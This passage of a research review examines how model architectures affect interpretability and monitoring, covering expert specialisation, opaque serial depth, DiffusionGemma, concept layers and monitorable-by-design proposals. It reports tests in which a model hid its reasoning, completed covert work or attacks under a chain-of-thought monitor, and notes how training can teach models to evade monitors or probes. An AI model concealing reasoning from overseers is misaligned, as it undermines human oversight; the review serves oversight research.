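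The two studies may differ because they chose their examples differently. Herbst and colleagues wrote each description from the 20 passages in which the expert had its largest effect on the residual stream. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict every routing decision, and their best explanations scored only 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. An expert could have one clear function when its effect is strongest and many others when it is weaker. A description based only on the strongest effects would miss those other functions, a weakness the SoLU team also found in its own neuron ratings.

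Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, doubt that experts can be interpreted separately from activations. The router is a linear map, so it sends tokens with similar activation vectors to similar sets of experts, a pattern they confirmed in five models. Interpreting the experts is therefore at least as hard as interpreting the activations. In deeper layers, unrelated prompts sometimes used nearly the same experts, and the experts used on a prompt did not predict those used while answering it. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that handles text from every subject.

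The clearest evidence for specialisation comes from experts nearly as small as single neurons. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), each expert can write to the residual stream in only one direction. Multiplying that direction by the unembedding matrix gives the words the expert promotes, so an analyst can read the expert's role from its weights.

### Neuron, weight or expert?

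| What is sparse | What becomes easier to read | Largest models tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (SoLU) | neurons, when strongly active | clear gain at 12 billion parameters, doubtful at 50 billion | almost none with normalisation |
| Weights | small circuits and some single weights | tens of millions of non-zero parameters | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Experts | neurons, on the tokens their expert receives; whole experts are disputed | tens of billions of parameters, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B | none, since developers choose the design for efficiency |

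Weight sparsity has produced by far the most complete explanations, but only in tiny models, and it takes too much compute for any developer to use in a product. Mixtures of experts are already in wide use, but the evidence that they are more readable depends on comparisons that favour them. SoLU takes little extra compute and was tested against closely matched models, but its benefit was smallest in the largest model and may come from hiding features.

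None of these studies trained the same safety probe on a sparse model and a matching dense one. Linear probes can work even when features don't align with individual neurons, so more interpretable components might mainly help an analyst work out why a model did something.

Weight sparsity might be more efficient in a mixture of experts. Gao and colleagues suggest this combination, in which a model could keep more non-zero weights without using all of them for every token. Interpreting the model would then also require explaining its router.

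## How much reasoning can happen between the points a monitor can read?

Sparse designs aim to make a network's components easier to interpret. A developer can instead limit how long the network computes before it must output something a person can read. Most current language models already have such a limit because of how information moves through a transformer.

### Why long reasoning has to be written down

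In a transformer, information can move up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but not back down. A result from the last layer gets back to the first layer only if the model turns it into a token, which then becomes part of the input. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits, while the model's residual stream has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits.

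Suppose that each of 1,000 numbered boxes contains the number of another box. A model starts at box 1, moves to the box whose number is inside, and has to find which box it reaches after 512 such moves. At one move per layer, this would take 512 layers. If the model writes down the number of each box it reaches, it can start each move from the first layer again, so a much shallower model is enough.

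The model can also take a shortcut by looking up, in one layer, where two moves lead from every box. The next layer can combine these results to cover four moves, and nine layers are enough for 512. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can recognise regular languages, which requires tracking a state through a series of updates, and can decide whether two points in a network are connected. Doubling the number of layers can therefore square the length of input a model can handle, for example from 100 items to 10,000.

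Other problems probably have no such shortcut. Planning when the outcomes of actions are uncertain is one example, if widely believed conjectures are true. A transformer has to write down intermediate results to solve long enough problems of this kind.

### Designs that need less writing

In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, without choosing a token. It can repeat this many times before it writes an answer. Meta's COCONUT is the best-known example.

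A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it chooses each token. Raschka points out that this doesn't by itself suppress the written chain of thought, but a model that does more computation per token may need to write fewer tokens.

Text diffusion models start with a block of random or blank tokens and revise the whole block over several rounds. Some pass only text from one round to the next, while others also pass hidden vectors.

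### How to compute a bound

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to compare such designs. They treat everything the system does, including feeding its outputs back in, as one large circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. They mark the values a person can read, such as the input and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked values that passes through no other marked value, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit must also be a reasonable size, because a gigantic lookup table could make any computation look shallow.

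Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. For a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output, the count is

- first hidden layer: 1 multiplication + 1 ReLU = 2
- second hidden layer: 1 multiplication + 2 rounds of addition + 1 ReLU = 4
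- output: 1 multiplication + 2 rounds of addition = 3

The total is 9. The same method gives 4,490 steps for Gemma 3 1B at its maximum text length. In 22 of its 26 layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers contributes 169 steps: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward part, 68 for four normalisations and 2 for adding to the residual stream. The other four layers attend to the whole text and contribute 181 steps each. Reading in a token and scoring the next one take another 48 steps.

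| Model | Layers | Upper bound at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The bound is 173 to 188 steps per layer in all four models, so it depends mostly on the number of layers. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps in the smallest model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that computes bounds from a model's code in a few seconds, although its bounds for these models are 27% to 29% higher than those calculated by hand.

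### From 60 steps to 60,000

The differences between designs are much larger than those between the Gemma models. If every token is readable, a model with 60 layers has an opaque serial depth of about 60 layers, however many tokens it writes. If the model takes 1,000 latent steps through the same layers, the depth is about 60,000 layers. At roughly 180 operations per layer, the two depths are about 11,000 and 11 million operations.

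A traditional recurrent network falls in between. Its hidden state carries information forward from token to token, but the last layer doesn't feed into the first. Over 1,000 tokens, a path can go up 60 layers and forward 1,000 steps, for a depth of about 1,060. If a model stores hidden vectors in a permanent memory and later reads and builds on them, its number of layers and the length of the text don't by themselves limit the depth.

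All these numbers depend on which values count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people or language models can answer questions about the computation from those values. The other is to ask whether training directly pushed the values to resemble human text, without also strongly pushing the network to use them for something else.

### DiffusionGemma

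Google's DiffusionGemma is a good test case because it isn't obvious how much reasoning it can do between the points a monitor can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary language model whose architecture it adapts.

DiffusionGemma writes text in blocks of 256 tokens, which begin as random tokens. In each round, it predicts a probability for every vocabulary entry at every position, keeps sampled tokens where it is confident, and puts new random tokens elsewhere. It also passes a vector for each position to the next round. This vector is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If a position is 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", the vector is 0.6 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.4 times that of "dog". Attention runs in both directions, so later words can influence earlier ones.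 A finished block becomes part of the prompt for the next block.

| Model | Upper bound at 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between rounds are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 |

The highest figure assumes 48 rounds, but DiffusionGemma normally stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third. Even then, the depth could be close to Gemma 4's or many times greater, depending on whether the vectors are readable.

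(The table also casts doubt on a suggestion by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that mixtures of experts have lower depth than dense models. They compared a 28-layer mixture with the 48-layer Gemma 3 12B, so the number of layers could explain much of the difference. In Gemma 4, the 26B mixture has a higher bound than the larger dense model.)

Engels and colleagues tested the vectors by removing most of the information in them. At each position, they kept only the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens, or only those above 3%, and made the rest equal. Scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks stayed about the same in both cases. If the model had stored important information in the pattern of small probabilities, its scores should have fallen.

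They then checked what the remaining tokens were, using 800 prompts from real users. With the 3% threshold, over 85% of the tokens, even in the first rounds, matched or resembled the final token at the same position or one within ten positions of it, so they were mostly guesses about the text to come. The other tokens could still carry reasoning that a reader would miss. The restriction might also hurt performance on particular problems without this showing in average benchmark scores.

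DiffusionGemma also did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of how much a monitor can infer from the written output, for example whether a hint influenced the answer. But its answers in these tests spanned many blocks, and between blocks it works like an ordinary transformer. The tests are therefore weak evidence about what a monitor could miss within one block.

In one case, part of DiffusionGemma's reasoning did not appear in its final text. The model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it. A monitor could see this only by reading the intermediate rounds. In another case, the model had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. It first wrote 9, then filled in the reasoning and corrected the answer to 8.

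Engels and colleagues limit their conclusion to DiffusionGemma because its vectors may be readable only because of its design and training. The model averages token embeddings, which keeps the vectors close to words. Intermediate states could be harder to read in a model that passes unrestricted vectors, works on much larger blocks, or goes through heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers.

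### A measure that developers can settle before training

Testing whether hidden vectors are readable requires a trained model, which is too late for a developer choosing between designs. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define readable points in a way that avoids this. They count a point as natural-language-rooted if

- pre-training taught the model to produce text, or other media that people understand, at that point;
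- nobody has since added outputs without a meaning learned in pre-training, such as hidden vectors or invented symbols;
- nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its activations.

Training also must not send gradients back through the tokens, since this could turn them into a private code. Knowing the architecture, the training plan and the intended deployment is enough to check all of these conditions. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the result, even if it garbles the written reasoning.

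| Design | Depth under this definition |
|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | one pass through the model, however long the text |
| Diffusion that passes on only tokens | one round |
| Mamba | moderately more than one pass |
| Layers looped k times per token | about k times one pass |
| COCONUT with 1,000 latent steps | 1,000 passes |
| Reasoning in invented symbols | one pass per symbol |

Mamba, a state-space model, updates a hidden state at every token, but its updates are linear, so two in a row are equivalent to a single one. For example, applying x → 2x + 1 and then x → 3x + 4 is the same as applying x → 6x + 7. A circuit can therefore combine 1,000 updates in pairs, which takes 10 rounds instead of 1,000. Nonlinear recurrent networks generally have no such shortcut.

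Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as having high depth because its vectors are outside the output space it learned in pre-training. They accept that people can often work out what the vectors encode, but expect this to become harder as models grow. They therefore count a design as opaque unless it meets the conditions, regardless of test results on the finished model.

They also allow more powerful operations, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and calculate normalisations in parallel with other work. This lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, so figures are comparable only if they use the same rules. Under these rules, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. They expect depth to double only every three to four years if current trends continue.

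Depth can also count steps that have little to do with reasoning. Each of the 61 layers in DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two lengthy normalisations, which add 12,200 steps in total. Each normalisation takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues consider counting these steps a flaw in their measure.

### What depth can't tell a monitor

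A low bound means that sufficiently long reasoning has to pass through text, but the text may not be an honest account of that reasoning. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without reasoning about the question in its chain of thought. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. Recalling a name takes few steps, so even a shallow model could do this.

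A reader may also understand each intermediate state without knowing how the model got from one to the next. If a diffusion model's draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", the reader knows that the model revised its answer but not why.

Hidden states can be readable even when the bound is high. DiffusionGemma's vectors are one example, and Riechers and colleagues used linear maps to recover the beliefs of small recurrent networks accurately. The bound is the longest computation that an architecture permits, while training determines how much of it the model uses. DiffusionGemma could carry out long hidden computations between rounds, but it seems to use the vectors mostly for guesses about nearby words.

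### What GPT-6 Astra can do without written reasoning

The system card reports that Astra can do far more than earlier OpenAI models when it isn't allowed to reason in writing, including on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, where the model can't move its reasoning into the answer or its use of tools. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without a chain of thought, Astra has a 50% chance of solving competition mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure is 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if its training data included similar problems.

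*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which separately tests a wider range of tasks, estimates a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The accuracies on individual tasks are more reliable. Accuracy rose from 28% to 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and from 63% to 100% on questions that require a chain of lookups, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku.

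Sheffield and colleagues think greater computational depth may have contributed significantly to the decline in Astra's monitorability. The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which may mean looped layers (cited in Fortune, 2026). According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that this could still be two or three times the depth of the models just before Astra, if those were shallower than GPT-4.

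OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over what its chain of thought contains. It found that this control rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning, but it doesn't say what caused that ability. Outsiders can't separate the effect of depth from that of better training without a version of Astra that has fewer loops and the same training.

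Parallel computation also matters, not just depth. In the wider test, adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. Extra tokens let the model compute more in parallel but add almost nothing to its serial depth.

Astra still had to write out its reasoning for harder problems. OpenAI gave it math problems that it normally needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to work on them secretly while doing a programming task. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could read both its reasoning and its actions detected the extra work every time.

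On tasks that need less reasoning, a model can leave out the chain of thought entirely. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, but did not ask it to hide anything. Some of the successful attacks contained no written reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them.

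## Can developers design for legibility, and what would it cost?

Opaque serial depth is one of the few readability measures that developers can calculate before training a model. But it only bounds how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. A monitor also has to recover specific facts from the model's activations, such as whether the model predicts that it will be wrong. Several groups have proposed architectures and training methods that would make this easier, but a developer can judge whether one is worth its drawbacks only if its goal is precisely defined.

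### What a design target needs

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want developers to build in modularity, sparsity and "audit hooks", which keep permanent records of a model's internal states. They accept that these constraints use up some of a model's capacity. But an engineer couldn't tell from this list how modular is modular enough, or how much capacity to give up for it. A usable target has to specify more:

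- A named signal, such as whether the next token is likely to be wrong. "Readable" is too vague, since a model can have small circuits and still hide its errors from a probe.
- A reading method, because a linear probe and a person looking at neurons need different things.
- A measure that developers can take before or during training, while they can still change the design.
- Matched controls, meaning ordinary models with the same data, tokenizer and compute, trained from several seeds.
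- A stated cost in compute or lost performance.

Orgad and colleagues would add that an interpretability method should beat standard alternatives, such as prompting and fine-tuning, without damaging other capabilities. For a redesigned model, the standard alternative is an ordinary model read with the best available tools.

### Readable parts on the path to the output

A probe reads a copy of the activations, so the model's answer never passes through it. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey designs whose readable parts are on the path to the output, so changing one changes what the model writes. They call this intrinsic interpretability and count mixtures of experts and weight-sparse models as examples.

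Another example is the Backpack language model, which gives each word several fixed "sense vectors" and predicts from a weighted sum of them. "Bank" might have one vector for rivers and one for money. An engineer who edits the money vector changes every prediction that uses it. The drawback is that the model can only combine meanings by adding them, which may not suit words that change each other's sense.

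Concept bottlenecks come closest to naming a signal. The model first predicts a set of concepts and then computes its answer from them. The survey describes several versions:

| Version | What the answer depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | one number per labelled concept | loses anything the concepts leave out |
| Hybrid | labelled concepts and an unlabelled side channel | the side channel may decide the answer |
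| Concept embeddings | one vector per labelled concept | a vector has room for unlabelled information |
| Codebook | a few vectors from a learned list | people have to work out what each entry means |

Gao and colleagues warn in the survey that researchers have tested most intrinsic designs only at small or moderate scale. Researchers also tend to evaluate these designs by sparsity or modularity, which doesn't reliably show whether people understand the model.

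### A language model with a concept layer

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a much larger example, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. It has 8 billion parameters and a hybrid bottleneck just before its output layer. The team's labelling system turned tags from millions of documents into more than 33,000 concepts, from topics such as Mediterranean cuisine to styles such as sarcasm, and then labelled over a trillion tokens of text.

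For each token, the model does the following:

1. The transformer computes its final activation vector h as usual.
2. A small network gives every labelled concept a strength between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each concept's learned vector by its strength and adds up the results to get k.
3. A similar network does the same for a much larger set of unlabelled concepts, which gives u.
4. Whatever remains is the residual, ε = h − k − u.
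5. The output layer scores each possible token y with a vector W_y, so the score splits into three parts: k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y.

Suppose that h is (2, 1) and the output vector for "oven" is (2, −1), so "oven" scores 3. The score might break down like this:

| Part | Vector | Contribution to "oven" |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooking", strength 0.9 | (0.9, 0) | 1.8 |
| "Formal tone", strength 0.2 | (0, 0.2) | −0.2 |
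| Unlabelled concepts | (0.8, 0.5) | 1.1 |
| Residual | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 |

An engineer who removes "cooking" and holds the other parts fixed lowers the score to exactly 1.2. The parts would add up exactly even if the concepts were badly chosen, because the residual makes up any difference. The important number is the labelled concepts' contribution, which here is 1.6 of the 3 points. During training, the team randomly drops the residual so that the model learns not to depend on it.

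Training also adds three losses to the usual one for predicting tokens. The concept loss trains the model to assign the correct strength to each labelled concept. Its labels cover whole passages, so it combines the strengths at individual tokens. If a concept has strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at the three tokens the model is predicting, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, and the loss compares this with the label. A reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to supply the information missing from the labelled ones, and an independence loss penalizes them for repeating information the labelled ones already contain.

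To estimate how much the concept layer hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues rightly trained models with and without it. They did this for ordinary language models and for diffusion models like Steerling, over a thousandfold range of compute. The concept layer shifted the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount. All four interpretability measures improved with scale, including concept accuracy and the share of each prediction that passes through the concepts instead of the residual. Even a small shift in an exponent can have a large effect over a large enough increase in compute, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

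The concept layer accounts for 4% of Steerling's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect this share to fall below 1% at frontier scale. On benchmarks, Steerling averages within about 10% of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison is weak evidence of how the concept layer affects performance, since the other models also differ in data and training. The developer also has to label the training text, and Steerling's tool for finding similar training passages needs an index of about 808 gigabytes.

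A concept can also carry more information than its label suggests, a problem known as leakage. For example, "sports" could have a strength of 0.80 in passages about men and 0.83 in passages about women. Both numbers indicate sports, but the output layer could use the difference to choose between "he" and "she". The label "sports" would then mislead readers, even though the table of contributions would still be exact.

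For oversight, the larger limitation is that the concept layer comes after an ordinary transformer, which computes the concepts and does any planning. The layer shows only which concepts raised a word's score. The labels also describe text, so a "deception" concept might respond to a novel about a swindler but not to a model that is deceiving its user. The team's four measures don't test whether the concept layer detects harmful intent better than a linear probe on the matching model without one.

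### Interpretable to whom?

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from the reader (a person, a group or another AI system) instead of the network. The designer states what a particular reader can understand. The method then turns this into properties that the model must preserve and builds them into the training loss or the architecture.

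Their main example is a reader with a fixed vocabulary, a way to judge how well each word applies, and limited time. Such a reader might rate an object 0.9 for "round" and 0.3 for "small", and multiply the two to get 0.27 for "small and round". A model is interpretable to this reader if it meets three conditions:

- Any change that makes an object larger in the reader's judgement also raises the model's score for "size".
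- Changing something outside the concepts, such as the background of a picture, leaves the output alone.
- The model combines concepts only in ways the reader can follow, which rules out a rule with a thousand parts.

Barbiero and colleagues call these conditions symmetries. The first is a symmetry only in a loose sense, because it includes changes that enlarge an object but not the ones that shrink it back, so the changes don't form a group.

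Each condition becomes a constraint that a certain quantity must not rise above zero. This quantity measures how far a model is from being interpretable, so developers can track it during training. They can add the constraint to the loss, which makes the model more likely to satisfy it but doesn't guarantee that it will, or they can use an architecture that satisfies it on every input. This is similar to the earlier contrast between learned and built-in equivariance.

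According to the paper, language models built this way match equivalent opaque ones, and the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of poor design. A trade-off could still arise if the concepts leave out information the model needs. For example, a model that uses only size and roundness would have to give the same label to an apple and a tennis ball that are equally small and round. The designer can add concepts, though eventually there will be too many for a reader to follow, or let the model use information outside the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues do the latter by adding a separate residual model, and they shield the interpretable part from it. An auditor would then need to know how often the residual model determines the answer, as with Steerling.

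The framework is still useful for stating a target. If the reader is a linear probe for harmful intent, the first condition requires that any change that makes a prompt more harmful raise the probe's score. Developers could test this with pairs of prompts while the model trains. They would have to decide which changes make a prompt more harmful, because no symmetry determines this.

### Keeping a signal readable during training

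Carmichael's signal engineering would train the model to preserve a readable signal without changing its architecture. The target is unusually specific because it names the signal (whether the model is getting a token wrong), the reader (a linear probe) and the measure (observability, which developers can compute at every checkpoint). Developers could measure the loss in performance by comparing the model's perplexity with that of a control run trained with the same recipe but without the extra objective. But Carmichael proposed the idea after studying existing models, so there are no figures yet for how much of the signal such training would preserve or how much it would raise perplexity.

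The simplest way to design for legibility would be to add the probe's error to the training loss. The network could reduce that error by writing a copy of its uncertainty signal into a direction that only the probe reads. The probe would score well in training, but the copy might stop matching the model's real uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. A concept bottleneck reduces this risk by making the output depend on what the monitor reads.

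Experiments on written reasoning suggest that readability can respond to training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a final training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They define this as mutual information, which measures how much knowing the chain C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

I(C; Y) = Σ p(c, y) log₂ [p(c, y) / (p(c) p(y))]

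If a model refuses half of all requests and its reasoning always reveals which ones, the reasoning carries 1 bit of information about refusal. It carries 0 bits if the model writes the same boilerplate every time. The team first tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, text monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses.

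The objective needs neither labels nor a monitor, so the model isn't directly learning to satisfy a particular reader. But mutual information doesn't require plain language, since a model that always writes about sunlight before it refuses and about rain before it complies also scores 1 bit. The monitors' improvement is evidence that the models didn't do this, though a longer or stronger training run might produce this kind of code.

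### Putting dangerous capabilities in labelled experts

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, propose a three-stage architecture in which a monitor reads which parts of the model are active. First, a "commander", similar to an ordinary mixture of experts, handles general reasoning and planning, and some of its experts carry labels such as deception or long-term strategy. A router then sends each token to a general module or to specialist modules for subjects such as virology and hacking. Finally, shared layers combine the results into an output.

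The most important warning sign would be a dangerous subject combined with strategic planning. A biology student might use the virology module, and a chess player might use the strategy experts, but few harmless tasks should make heavy use of both. If virology appeared in 1% of conversations and heavy strategic planning in 2%, and the two were independent, only 200 conversations in a million would contain both. In practice they would be related. A security team that simulates an attacker needs both hacking skills and deception, so this signal would probably flag much of its legitimate work.

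Ordinary experts tend to cover several unrelated topics, so training would have to keep each labeled expert to its topic. Text about viruses would go to the virology expert, while the rest of the network stayed frozen or learned less from it. Watts and Sokol would also exempt experts on dangerous topics from load balancing, because spreading tokens evenly across experts would send these ones unrelated text.

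The proposal reports no experiments but describes five that would test, among other things, whether routing reveals a capability when the model writes no reasoning, and whether removing a module removes the skill. It cites a related method that lost about 6% in performance, and suggests that a loss below 10% would support the idea. Reading the routing takes little compute, while the proposal cites overheads of up to 20% of inference cost for monitoring with language models.

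Watts and Sokol acknowledge that a skill may leak into shared layers, or that a model may assemble it from harmless parts such as chemistry and planning. They argue that a model would still find it easier to use the specialist module than to manage without it. This is plausible for skills learned during training, but less so for an agent that reads about a new technique online. Labelling the dangerous parts of a model is also risky, because anyone who can change the routing knows where to find them, so they suggest keeping the weights of some modules private.

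### Measuring what architecture does to monitoring

Developers could at least record how their design choices affect monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that frontier developers consider these effects when making development decisions, because the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile. The issue became more urgent in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was reported to use recurrent depth. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

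OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing its steps down, and how well it controls what its chain of thought contains. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

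The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. These tests come after the developer has chosen an architecture. For the tests to influence that choice, developers would have to run them on small models with different designs and publish the results, together with a bound on opaque serial depth.

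### Why a good target might still fail

Commercial pressure is an obstacle. Reasoning without writing out the steps makes a model faster and more capable, so an architecture that scores badly on OpenAI's proxy may be the better product. Weight-sparse models are far too expensive to compete, whereas mixtures of experts spread because they saved compute. Watts and Sokol expect developers to resist any design that makes a model meaningfully less capable. A legible design therefore needs to add little cost and lose little capability, or bring some other benefit. Steerling's developers can correct some behaviours by adjusting a concept instead of retraining, and compartments would let a company remove a dangerous skill altogether. Regulators or customers could also require legibility, but they would need a measure precise enough to write into a rule.

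A legibility measure can improve without the model becoming easier to oversee. Anthropic's SoLU models seem to have scored better partly by hiding features, and concepts that leak extra information can also raise a score. Developers can guard against this by keeping a second reading method out of training and using it only for evaluation. If a concept layer's score keeps improving while independent probes and interventions find no change, the developer has probably optimised only the measure.

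Training can also make information unreadable to the monitor, and how likely this is depends on what the training rewards. If a developer penalises a model whenever a deception probe fires, the model can avoid the penalty by being honest or by representing deception in a direction that the probe doesn't read. If the developer instead rewards the model when the probe is correct, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone, the model gains nothing by hiding deception from the probe. Watts and Sokol similarly say that penalties on routing should depend on the task's label and never on a monitor's alarm.

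Later training may undo this protection. Reinforcement learning on hacking tasks rewards any successful method, including one that doesn't use the hacking module. Watts and Sokol propose to test this by fine-tuning a model with a penalty for using a labelled expert. If the skill disappears, it was confined to that expert, but if it turns up elsewhere in the network, the routing signal is unreliable.

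### Could better reading tools be enough?

Developers could also keep whatever architecture works best and improve the tools that read it. The two best-known interpretability teams have moved toward such practical uses. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. Lindsey describes a shift at Anthropic toward work that could help within 6 to 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text are proving feasible to build and are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

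The main advantage of tools is that developers can apply them to an existing model, whereas a new architecture has to wait for the next training run. Developers can also control how much they spend on a tool by choosing how often to run it. A tool that doubles the cost of a conversation but runs on only 2% of conversations adds 2% to the total cost, the same as a design that adds 2% to the cost of every token.

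Madsen and colleagues reply that ordinary models aren't trained to be readable, so a tool may find structure that the model doesn't use. They cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random sparse autoencoders matched trained ones on some standard tests. They add that two equally accurate models can yield contradictory explanations. A concept layer keeps the same list of concepts across training runs, so analysts don't have to start again with each new model. They do have to check each one for leakage, because a concept's content can change even if its label doesn't.

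The urgency Lindsey describes applies to both approaches. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted. Tools that translate activations could be tried in such investigations now. They could also be used on models such as Steerling, where describing the residual might show what the labelled concepts miss.
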